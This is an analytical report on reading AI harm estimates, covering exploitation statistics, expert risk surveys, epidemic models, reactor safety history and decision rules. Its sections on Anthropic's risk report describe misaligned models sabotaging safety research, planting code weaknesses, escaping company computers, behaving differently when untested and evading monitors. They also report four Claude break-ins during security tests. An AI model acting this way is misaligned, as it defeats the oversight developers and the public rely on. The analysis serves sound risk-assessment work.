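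VulnCheck calculates the share by dividing the number of newly exploited flaws of any age by the number of flaws published in the same period (*State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026), so it is also not the probability that attackers will exploit a new flaw. Many of the exploited flaws are old. Of the 884 in 2025, 422 were published that year, according to CyberScoop. Exploitation often begins months or years after publication, so nobody knows yet what share of the flaws published in 2026 attackers will eventually exploit.

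The share of published flaws that are exploited can also fall while the number exploited barely changes. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier years. In July, Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reported no rise in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws.

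VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws from January to June, which leaves 868 of the 1,363 for the next four and a half months. If the company counted both periods in the same way, the monthly average rose from 83 to 193. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Google also said in October that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. VulnCheck's share was close to 1.4% in both halves of the year, so it did not reflect this increase.

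One way to avoid the problem is to publish both counts. The website Zero Day Clock shows recorded and exploited flaws side by side and never divides one by the other. It does this because more organisations may now register flaws, which raises the number of records even if the software and the attackers haven't changed.

Even the number of exploited flaws doesn't measure damage. The catalogue counts a flaw once, whether attackers use it against one company or thousands. It also leaves out the attacks that defenders prevented by using AI to find and fix flaws.

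### Adding risks that overlap

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. It is easy to read this as near-certainty that something terrible will happen. Suppose each of the 18 has a chance of exactly 10%. The chance of at least one catastrophe then depends on how they coincide:

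- If all 18 happen together or not at all, it is 10%.
- If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.
- If they coincide as little as possible, it is 100%, because the probabilities add up to 180%, which is enough to put at least one catastrophe in every possible future.

A shared cause can keep the chance of at least one catastrophe near the low end. Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments and companies lose control of AI development. If they do, each catastrophe has an independent 50% chance of occurring, and otherwise none occurs. Each catastrophe still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is at most 20%.

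Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that they did not assess this joint probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Correlation does not change the expected number of risks that lead to catastrophe, which is 18 × 10% = 1.8. But some of the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If one disaster falls into two categories, the 1.8 includes it twice.

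The experts' answers for the five most severe risks were 21.5%, 21.0%, 18.0%, 16.6% and 12.8%. Different groups of 34 to 163 experts gave these answers, because each expert rated only the risks in her own field. Someone who held all five beliefs would have to put the chance of at least one of these catastrophes between 21.5% and 89.9%, and at 63% if she thought them independent.

Readers can also mistake a risk over several years for a yearly risk. If the yearly risk is constant, a 10% risk over five years is equivalent to 1 − 0.9^(1/5) = 2.1% a year. A reader who took the 10% for a yearly figure would calculate a five-year risk of 41%. Someone who expects AI to become more dangerous should put less of the 10% in the first year and more in the last.

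Readers can also misunderstand what counts as a catastrophe. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* describes a one-in-five chance of dangerous capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions". More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale intangible harm such as the collapse of democracy. At the $8.75 million per death that Righetti uses, $100 billion is equivalent to about 11,400 deaths, so the threshold for deaths is almost 90 times as high as the threshold for financial losses.

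It would also be wrong to multiply 21% by a million and report at least 210,000 expected deaths, because an event can count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study without killing anyone.

Finally, the figure of 18 risks applies to a future without additional safeguards. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, also lists the experts' answers for a future in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that case, only five of the 24 risks stay above 10%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities falls from 21.5% to 12%, and the estimate for competitive pressure between developers falls from 16.6% to 7%. Saeri and colleagues described these efforts only briefly, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

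### A yearly average and the size of an outcome

Righetti compares his estimate of AI-enabled epidemics with the definition of "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous abilities. He gives the threshold as $100 billion. The 12,000 deaths that his scenario adds have a yearly cost of about the same amount, so he concludes that the scenario would meet the definition.

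The two amounts are the same but measure different things. OpenAI's definition describes how bad an outcome is, while Righetti's figure is meant as an average over all possible outcomes, including the many years without an epidemic. A $1 trillion loss would be severe even if its yearly chance were one in a million, which makes the expected loss only $1 million a year. A certain loss of $90 billion falls short of OpenAI's threshold, although its expected loss is 90,000 times as large. The amounts also match partly by coincidence, because Righetti's calculation uses medians that he calls expected values.

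His conclusion still holds if one compares the threshold with the damage from the epidemic itself. At his average of 2.5 million deaths, an epidemic would do about $22 trillion of damage, more than 200 times the threshold. Even 100,000 deaths, the low end of his 90% interval, would amount to $875 billion of damage.

But an epidemic with 2.5 million deaths is severe whether or not AI helped to cause it, so a developer can't use the definition to tell how much a model adds to the risk. The developer has to look at the probability, which rises in Righetti's estimate from 0.15% to 1.05% a year, or from 0.75% to 5.1% over five years. A company could reasonably decide that this increase requires new safeguards, but to do so it would need a limit on the probability of severe harm.

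Righetti also argues that the increase would move the risk into a more concerning category in schemes such as the UK's National Risk Register. This is a better comparison because the register rates likelihood and impact separately. The impact stays in the same range, and the likelihood is about seven times as high.

Comparing two probabilities can mislead in the same way if they refer to outcomes of different sizes. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments that put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the Delphi experts' 10% or more. One tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million, so some of the gap would exist even if everybody agreed about the risks. The rest may be real disagreement, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than experienced forecasters do.

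### Total harm and added harm

Some AI models have open weights, meaning anybody can download and run them. In an online discussion, one writer guessed that releasing such models, once they could significantly help amateurs with biological weapons, would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation. This was an estimate of marginal risk, or the additional deaths compared with a world where nobody releases such models openly and closed models have good safeguards against this misuse.

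A reader replied that epidemics killed an average of 0.0287% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. At that rate, epidemics would kill 2.36 million of the 8.23 billion people alive in 2025 each year, so another 100,000 deaths would be an increase of 4.2%. The reader didn't know whether this made the guess too high or too low.

If both figures are right, epidemics would kill 2.46 million people a year in a world with these models. Attributing all of those deaths to the models, rather than only the added ones, would overstate their effect by a factor of about 25.

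A percentage increase depends on the baseline chosen for comparison. Another 100,000 deaths a year would be an increase of 4.2% over the historical average, which covers all epidemics and is high largely because of a few terrible ones, such as the influenza of 1918. It would be an increase of more than 1,000% over Righetti's baseline, which covers only deliberate epidemics and has a rough mean of 8,000 deaths a year. The number of additional deaths, rather than the percentage, matters for deciding whether to release the models.

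It is therefore more useful to check how often the guess implies attacks would happen than to compare it with the historical average. If an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average, 100,000 expected deaths a year correspond to an increase of 4 percentage points in the annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti's scenario adds about 0.9 percentage points using his medians, or a little over two using the rough means. The guess is higher than either, but Righetti's scenario doesn't specify that the models have open weights, so the two cover different circumstances.

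The guess also depends on the safeguards of closed models. If those safeguards were so poor that attackers using closed models would already cause 70,000 of the 100,000 deaths, releasing open models would add only 30,000. The release would look safer because the rest of the industry was more dangerous, so anyone who quotes a marginal figure has to state the baseline it assumes.

Developers' marginal risks can also sum to less than the harm they cause together. Suppose that two companies release equally capable open models, and that either model alone would lead to the same 100,000 deaths a year as both together. If one company had held back, attackers would have used the other model, so each company can correctly claim that its release added no deaths. But if both had held back, there would have been 100,000 fewer deaths a year. A regulator who added up the marginal risks would get zero,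 so she would have to estimate the effect of both releases together.

### A checklist for quoted figures

Before using a quoted figure, a reader can check seven things. The table applies them to two of the figures above.

| Check | OpenAI's 0.15% | Righetti's 14,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: what does the figure count? | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, whatever the cause | Deaths in epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause on purpose |
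| Unit | Share of users | Deaths per year |
| Exposure | About 800 million weekly users | About 220 million people with enough money to try |
| Horizon | One week | One year |
| Baseline | None | 2,000 deaths a year without further AI progress |
| Safeguards assumed | Not relevant, because the figure describes users and not ChatGPT's responses | No new ones |
| Statistic reported | One initial estimate without an interval | Median, with a 90% interval of about 1,200 to 305,000 |

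## Have published estimates held up under review and against events?

Reviewers can check the reasoning behind a harm estimate as soon as a developer publishes it. Checking the estimate against events takes longer, and for very rare harms it can take centuries. Reviews of published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI have mostly checked the reasoning, while estimates for nuclear reactors have also been checked against events.

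### How Anthropic defines misalignment risk

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* covers the models the company had on July 15, 2026, chiefly Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. It defines misalignment risk as the expected total unmitigated catastrophic harm from these models' misaligned computations. A computation is misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it, for example as unethical or illegal. This applies even if nobody can observe the computation, but honest mistakes such as sloppy code do not count.

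Anthropic then divides the total into parts:

- total = harm through eight listed pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from misalignment that somebody engineered on purpose
- harm through the eight pathways = harm from known misalignment + harm from unknown pervasive misalignment + harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment
- each of these three terms = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

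The pathways include deliberately doing poor safety research, planting hidden weaknesses in code, and escaping to computers the company doesn't control. Misalignment counts as known if there is reason to think it probably exists. Pervasive misalignment affects a broad range of inputs, so it should show up in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only in circumstances narrow enough for tests to miss. The two unknown terms cover only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the pathways.

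Anthropic's main claims imply these ratings:

| Misalignment | Probability that it occurs | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, for probability and harm combined | Rated together with probability | Low |

The blogger thezvi calls the formulas accounting identities, true but not obviously useful because nobody knows how to measure the factors. In the same post, thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind, since a model might be misaligned only when it is confident nobody is testing it.

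### When the worst harms are the hardest to stop

The three factors give the right total only if the analyst weights the unmitigated fraction by harm. Suppose that misalignment, if it occurs, takes one of two invented forms:

- In 90% of cases the model sabotages a research project. This would do $10 million of damage, and safeguards prevent 95% of it.
- In 10% of cases it escapes from the company's computers. This would do $10 billion of damage, and safeguards prevent half of it.

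The expected harm before safeguards is $1.009 billion. Safeguards leave 5% of the harm from sabotage, or $0.45 million, and 50% of the harm from escapes, or $500 million. The correct unmitigated fraction is this remaining harm divided by the harm before safeguards, which is 49.6%. The plain average of the two unmitigated fractions is 90% × 5% + 10% × 50% = 9.5%, which would put the remaining harm at $96 million, less than a fifth of the correct figure. Anthropic's phrase for this factor, "likely to be mitigated", could describe a fraction calculated either way.

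Anthropic avoids part of this problem by assessing reversible and irreversible threats separately. It argues that for most reversible threats, a model would have to make many attempts, so monitoring would probably catch at least one. If monitoring has an independent 20% chance of catching each of 20 attempts, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one. But if the attempts look so alike that it catches all or none, the chance is only 20%. Staff also already see and tolerate some kinds of misalignment, so thezvi doubts that a dangerous attempt would stand out.

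The unmitigated fraction must also describe the cases in which misalignment actually occurs. Much of the argument depends on Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight on purpose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that this claim is false, with these invented consequences:

| | Probability of pervasive misalignment | Fraction unmitigated |
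|---|---|---|
| Claim true (90%) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Claim false (10%) | 5% | 90% |

Multiplying the average probability (0.59%) by the average fraction (18%) gives 0.11%. Multiplying within each row before averaging gives 0.46%, about four times as much. If pervasive misalignment exists and nobody has noticed it, oversight has probably failed, along with the safeguards that depend on it. Anthropic rates this fraction less favourably than the other two, but thezvi thinks even "somewhat likely to be mitigated" is too optimistic.

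### What the word "low" leaves out

Anthropic's reasoning implied that the risk through the eight pathways was very low, but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The higher rating is reasonable, because an expected total should include the chance that the argument is wrong. thezvi agrees with the rating and adds that it could not have been lower, because Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a sum of harms cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

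Without a number, readers cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means the expected harm doubled or rose a hundredfold. They also cannot compare the harm with the benefits of a release, or add up several low risks. No one can later check the estimate against events, because "low" is consistent with both a catastrophe next year and a century without one.

In the safety policy that introduced its risk reports, Anthropic (2026) described them as documents that "quantify risk". According to a footnote in the first, the February *Risk Report* (2026), if AI sabotage made a global catastrophe 50% more likely, the expected harm from sabotage would be about half the expected harm from the catastrophe itself. This calculation gives a ratio but not the absolute amount of expected harm. Sabotage would add one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe if that chance were otherwise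 2%, but only a hundredth of a point if it were 0.02%.

Anthropic's verbal ratings, such as "low", have an advantage when nobody can defend a number. A figure such as 0.3% would look like a measurement, and people would quote it without its assumptions. With a verbal rating, readers keep their attention on the claims behind it, which reviewers can dispute one at a time. Anthropic could keep this advantage and still say roughly which powers of ten it means by "low".

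### What METR's reviewers found

METR had several reasons for rejecting the argument in Anthropic's February report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey of how staff used the model. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

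On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the rating. It agreed in the end because its own tests suggested that the model could not automate any key field, and because there were no public reports of it doing so. The rating therefore held up even though Anthropic's argument for it was weak. In later reports, a weak argument could lead to the same rating for a more dangerous model.

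METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

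METR had far more access for the other part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, roughly the point at which AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

Anthropic wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite and gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

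METR also estimated that benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal on each side of 1.9, the true factor has about a 40% chance of being above 2.

This comparison with the threshold is rough. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, and counting only that share would lower the factor from 1.9 to about 1.7. But Anthropic's threshold compares progress with the pace before AI assistance. Its staff already used AI before October 2025, so the factor may be higher when measured against that earlier pace.

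Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other developers how to go faster.

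### The reactor estimate of 1975

WASH-1400, the American reactor safety study of 1975, put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or an average of one melt every 200 years across 100 reactors. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, but could not say whether its probabilities were too high or too low. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary in January 1979. Two months later, about half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

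American power reactors had run for only about 430 reactor-years by the end of that year. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%. The world total has since grown to roughly 20,000 reactor-years. The observed rate depends on what one counts. The last column of the table assumes that the study's rate was right and that core melts are independent.

| What counts | Number | Reactor-years | One per | Chance of at least this many |
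|---|---|---|---|---|
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents at light-water reactors worldwide | 2 | 16,000 | 8,000 | 19% |
| Damaged light-water reactors worldwide | 4 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 0.9% |
| Accidents at all power reactors | 3 | 20,000 | 6,700 | 8% |
| All damaged power reactors | 5 | 20,000 | 4,000 | 0.4% |
| The same, plus partial melts in early designs | about 12 | 20,000 | 1,700 | under one in a billion |

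Defenders of the study prefer the narrow counts because they think it unfair to test an estimate on kinds of reactor the study did not cover. The study covered two American plants, both cooled by ordinary water. Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded in 1986, had a very different design, as did the early reactors in the last row, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit.

Critics answer that people used the figure as evidence about nuclear power in general. They also point to Fukushima, where a tsunami led to three core melts in 2011. These were light-water reactors, but WASH-1400 had given little weight to earthquakes and floods. Critics who count each reactor separately overstate the statistical evidence, because the same tsunami disabled all three.

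The estimate is compatible with the narrow counts, although the observed rate is still 2.5 to four times as high, and it looks far too low against the broad counts. The study did better on causes than on the overall rate. It had found that small leaks and operators' mistakes were more dangerous than the large pipe breaks that worried regulators most, and Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve that operators misread.

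### Forecasts of AI's abilities and of losses from cybercrime

One forecast from the 2025 survey of experts on epidemics has already proved wrong. Most of the experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists only after 2030, but it did so at least five years earlier than they expected.

Suppose one forecaster agreed with both of the survey's median forecasts for 2028: a risk of 0.3% overall, and 1.5% if AI met this condition. She could have given the condition at most a 20% chance of being met by 2028, because 20% × 1.5% accounts for the whole 0.3%. Once she learned that a model had met it, her forecast should have risen towards 1.5%, a factor of five, even if her view of the danger had not changed. She might instead decide that the test was a poorer guide to real laboratory work than she had thought, and raise her forecast by less. We can't tell from the early result whether 1.5% was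 right.

Apparently nobody has published a comparison of Murray and colleagues' cyber risk models with observed losses. Such a comparison would be difficult because the models ignore safeguards and improvements in defences, and because losses also change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, AI models improved in 2024, but ransomware payments fell by about a third, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency. Chainalysis credited police action and victims who refused to pay. Testing the risk models would require an estimate of what losses would have been without AI.

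### Why a few quiet years say little

Suppose an analyst thinks the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic is equally likely to be 0.15% or 1.05%, Righetti's estimates before and after AI progress. The chance of five years without such an epidemic is 99.3% at the lower rate and 94.9% at the higher one, so five such years should raise her probability for the lower rate only from 50% to 51%. Raising it to 95% would take about 325 years without an epidemic.

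Rejecting a rate of 1% a year with 95% confidence takes about 300 years without an event, by the rule of three. Over 400 nuclear reactors are running, so analysts can observe 300 reactor-years in less than one calendar year. For a global catastrophe, there is only one world to observe, so the same test would take about 300 calendar years.

A single epidemic would be much stronger evidence. It is about seven times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one, so the analyst would raise the higher rate's probability from 50% to about 87%. But analysts can test parts of an estimate without waiting for an epidemic.

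### Attempts, near misses and safeguard failures

Attempts are more common than successes. Righetti's central values imply about 2.6 attempts a year before further AI progress and 5.2 in his scenario, if people without the necessary skills try as often as people with them. Over five years, the totals would be 13 and 26. If investigators treated 20 or more attempts as evidence for the scenario, they would wrongly favour it about 5% of the time at the lower rate and correctly favour it about 91% of the time at the higher rate.

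This would test his weakest input within a few years. It would not show whether AI helps people succeed, and the count could rise only because the police looked harder. To prevent that, investigators would have to use the same detection method throughout.

Near misses can test an estimate too, if analysts know how close each one came to an accident. After Three Mile Island, American researchers reviewed reactor incidents from 1969 to 1979 and estimated the probability that the remaining safety systems would have failed in each. An incident with a 1% chance of ending in core damage counted as 0.01 accidents. They added these fractions and divided by the number of reactor-years, which gave 1.7 to 4.5 serious accidents per 1,000 reactor-years, at least 34 times the rate in WASH-1400.

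That estimate proved too high for later decades. Even its lower end implies about eight more accidents in the United States since 1979, and there have been none. Plants became safer after Three Mile Island, and industry critics thought the researchers had overestimated how often the remaining systems would fail. Counting near misses gave a warning sooner than waiting for accidents would have, but the researchers still had to use judgement to convert the counts into a rate.

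For AI, the four break-ins by Claude models during security tests are near misses of this kind. The widest search covered 481 million transcripts, which gives a rate of one incident per 120 million, but few of those models had internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first scan covered 141,000 transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access, and three of the incidents were among them. That gives a rate of one in 47,000, more than 2,500 times as high. The higher rate is the better figure for a model that can reach the internet while believing it is in a simulation, but neither rate describes ordinary use.

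The four incidents are not independent evidence either. All occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the internet. One cause produced several events, as at Fukushima. To calculate expected harm from these incidents, an analyst would also need the probability that such a break-in leads to something serious, which cannot be estimated from four cases.

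Safeguard failures provide a check on estimates of the unmitigated fraction, the share of dangerous requests that get through. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests when it is running, but is off 2% of the time. The share that gets through is 98% × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, three times the 1% expected from tests of the running filter. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters on its contractors' platforms, which The Next Web considered more serious than the misalignment rating, was a failure of this kind. A developer can measure how often a filter is off by sending it harmless test requests every day and checking whether it responds.

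## When is an expected total a good guide to a decision?

The simplest rule for deciding whether to release a model is to subtract expected harm from expected benefit and choose the option with the highest result. This rule works well for common, moderate harms, but it is harder to defend when most of the expected total comes from a rare disaster or when nobody knows the probabilities.

### The case for expected value

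An expected total includes every outcome the analyst has listed, so neither the most likely outcome nor the worst one settles the decision alone. It counts each death equally, whoever dies and however many others die in the same accident. If harms and benefits are in the same unit, the developer can also use it to compare a release with a delay or an extra safeguard.

Expected value is easiest to justify for someone who makes many decisions. If a regulator rules on thousands of small, unrelated risks, the total harm will be close to the sum of the expected totals. Choosing the option with the lowest expected harm each time therefore keeps the overall harm low. This argument doesn't extend to a disaster that can happen only once.

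Paté-Cornell relies on a more general argument from John von Neumann's axioms of rational preference, one of which is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. Anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms chooses as if to maximize expected *utility*, a measure of how good or bad each outcome is for them. Utility need not be proportional to money or deaths. Suppose a company owns $100 million and has a 1% chance of losing $90 million. The expected loss is $900,000. If the company's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, it should pay up to $2.3 million for full insurance. A government with thousands of separate risks of this size has much less reason to pay more than the expected loss.

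### Putting a price on a death

Analysts use the value of a statistical life to compare deaths with benefits. Suppose a safety feature lowers the yearly chance of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of 100,000 people, which prevents one death a year on average. If each person would pay $87.50 for it, the group would pay $8.75 million, the value Righetti uses.

In 2008, Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn guide for inspectors of chemical sites, says companies must adopt a reasonable safety measure even if it costs more than its benefit is worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. The guide mentions a suggested upper limit of ten times the benefit. A measure that prevents 0.01 deaths a year for 30 years prevents 0.3 expected deaths, worth £495,000.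 If the risk is close to the limit of what is tolerable, a company might have to spend almost £5 million on that measure.

Critics object that rich people can pay more for safety, so a value based on willingness to pay could justify protecting them better than poor people. Agencies usually avoid this by using one value for everyone. Another objection is that the value comes from choices about very small risks. Someone who would accept $87.50 for an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death would probably not accept $8.75 million to die for certain. At that price, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $70,000 trillion, more than 500 times the world's yearly output, and it is hard to say what such a sum means.

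A single total also leaves out who bears the risk. Suppose an AI product is worth $5 a year to each of 10 million users but kills two people a year in a group of 1,000. The benefit is $50 million and the deaths cost $17.5 million, so the product has a positive expected value. But each member of the group has a 1 in 500 chance of being killed each year. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable for members of the public, practically whatever the benefits. Below that limit, it mainly compares costs with benefits. Combining a limit on individual risk with a comparison of totals seems sensible, and HSE said in 2025 that it does not intend to change the principles.

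### Ten deaths a year or a small chance of a million

Suppose one technology kills ten people every year, and another has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing a million. Both have an expected total of ten deaths a year, but many people would treat them differently.

Safety regulators compare such risks with a frequency-severity curve, or F-N curve, which shows how often accidents kill *N* or more people. It is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the measure of damage and frequency in place of probability. HSE uses a single point on this curve's graph as its criterion, and judges a major industrial site intolerable if accidents that kill 50 or more people would happen more than once in 5,000 years.

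HSE derived this criterion from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam.

To judge accidents of other sizes, an analyst needs a line through the point. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form:

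frequency of *n* or more deaths ≤ *C* / *n*^*α*

If *α* is 1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. TU Delft calls this line risk neutral. If *α* is 2, such accidents must be a hundred times as rare. The Netherlands uses this steeper slope for industrial sites.

The table shows how far the two technologies exceed each line if both lines pass through HSE's point. It splits the first technology into two cases because the ten deaths may occur separately or together. A million deaths is far outside the range HSE had in mind, so the figures show only the effect of the slope.

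| Risk | Times over the limit, *α* = 1 | Times over the limit, *α* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten accidents a year, one death each | 1,000 | 20 |
| One accident a year, ten deaths | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths | 1,000 | 20 million |

HSE's withdrawn guidance assumes a slope of 1. It reports that research had questioned explicit extra aversion to large accidents, and that expected deaths had become the preferred measure. It puts the upper limit at 75,000 and the level below which risk is broadly acceptable at 520, without units. The units are probably deaths per million years. For a site exactly on the line, with accidents of up to 1,000 deaths, the expected total is

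0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) = 0.075 deaths a year

That is 75,000 per million years. A line a hundred times lower that stops at 100 deaths gives about 520.

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. A site whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,000 years fails HSE's criterion, although its expected total is only 0.0125 deaths a year. A site exactly on the line passes with six times as many expected deaths. Evans and Verlander would instead minimize expected disutility, the average harm. An analyst could still give large accidents extra weight by assigning them a higher disutility.

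People disagree about whether accidents that kill many people at once deserve extra weight. A death is no worse for the victim because others die in the same accident, and money spent preventing one large accident might save more lives elsewhere. But a disaster can also overwhelm hospitals, destroy a community or, in the extreme, end humanity's future. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that inspectors should take account of large numbers of people being killed at once.

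Adding the knock-on harms to the severity is clearer than choosing a steeper slope. If a disaster that kills a million people directly would also cause 500,000 deaths from hunger and disease, including those deaths raises its expected total from 10 to 15 deaths a year. Readers can then dispute the 500,000, whereas they can't tell which additional harms a slope of 2 represents.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

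The two technologies also differ in how well anyone can know their rates of harm. A statistician can count ten deaths a year, but nobody can measure a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a global disaster. People often prefer a known risk to an unknown one, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion.

Daniel Ellsberg illustrated this in 1961 with an urn of 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. You can win $100 by betting on the colour of a ball drawn at random:

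- Bet on red, or bet on black. Most people choose red.
- Bet on "red or yellow", or bet on "black or yellow". Most people choose "black or yellow".

No single set of probabilities explains both choices. Preferring red in the first choice implies that the chance of black is below one third, while the second choice implies that it is above one third. People seem to choose the bets whose chances they know.

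Howard Raiffa objected to ambiguity aversion in Ellsberg's game by pointing out that you can toss a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or yellow. Your chance of winning is then exactly one third whatever the mix of those two colours, the same as for red, so someone who can choose her colour has no reason to pay extra for red. This is a strong objection in Ellsberg's game, but a developer can't toss a coin to choose whether to bet on a high or low harm rate.

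Another response to unknown probabilities is to use ranges instead of single figures. These ranges are called imprecise probabilities, and they avoid claiming knowledge that nobody has. Suppose a release brings 50 units of benefit and has a probability somewhere between 0.1% and 6% of doing 1,000 units of harm. Its expected net value is then between −10 and +49.

The philosopher Adam Elga showed how using a range of probabilities instead of a single number can lead to bad choices. One bet loses $10 if an event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't. A second bet, offered immediately afterwards, wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if you can only say that the event's probability is between 10% and 80%, each bet has an expected loss at one end of your range, so you may refuse both. Someone who defends using ranges can add a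 rule for sequences of choices, but then has to explain why earlier offers should affect a later bet.

The maxmin rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed in 1989, at least gives a definite answer. Under this rule, a decision-maker calculates each option's expected value using the probability in the range that is worst for it, then chooses the option with the highest result. This accounts for the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. In the release example, the worst-case expected value of release is −10, so the developer should withhold the model. If the top of the range were 4%, that value would be +10 and the developer should release it.

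Deciding by the worst case makes the decision depend entirely on one end of the range, usually the end with the least evidence. Raising the lower end from 0.1% to 3.9% would not change the decision. With a wide enough range, this rule would exclude nearly any release, and might also exclude withholding if people would use something more dangerous instead. It would be odd to let so much depend on a boundary that an expert may have chosen in a few seconds.

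### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme outcomes

The expected total has a similar problem when rare disasters dominate it. In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman argued that this can happen in cost-benefit analysis of climate change. We have too little data to know how quickly the probability falls as warming gets more extreme, and allowing for this uncertainty gives the distribution a fat tail. Extreme warming could also leave people with almost nothing, and an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less.

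A simplified example shows how these two assumptions combine. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that leaves people with some share of today's consumption, and that every share above a certain minimum is equally likely. Suppose also that people with a tenth as much value an extra dollar 100 times as highly. The expected value today of delivering one dollar to people after such a catastrophe is:

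- $1 if the minimum share is 1%
- $100 if the minimum share is 0.01%
- unlimited if there is no minimum

Taken literally, the last case means society should give up nearly everything today to protect people in that future. Weitzman did not recommend this. He accepted that a minimum makes the result finite, but pointed out that the result then depends heavily on that minimum, which nobody knows.

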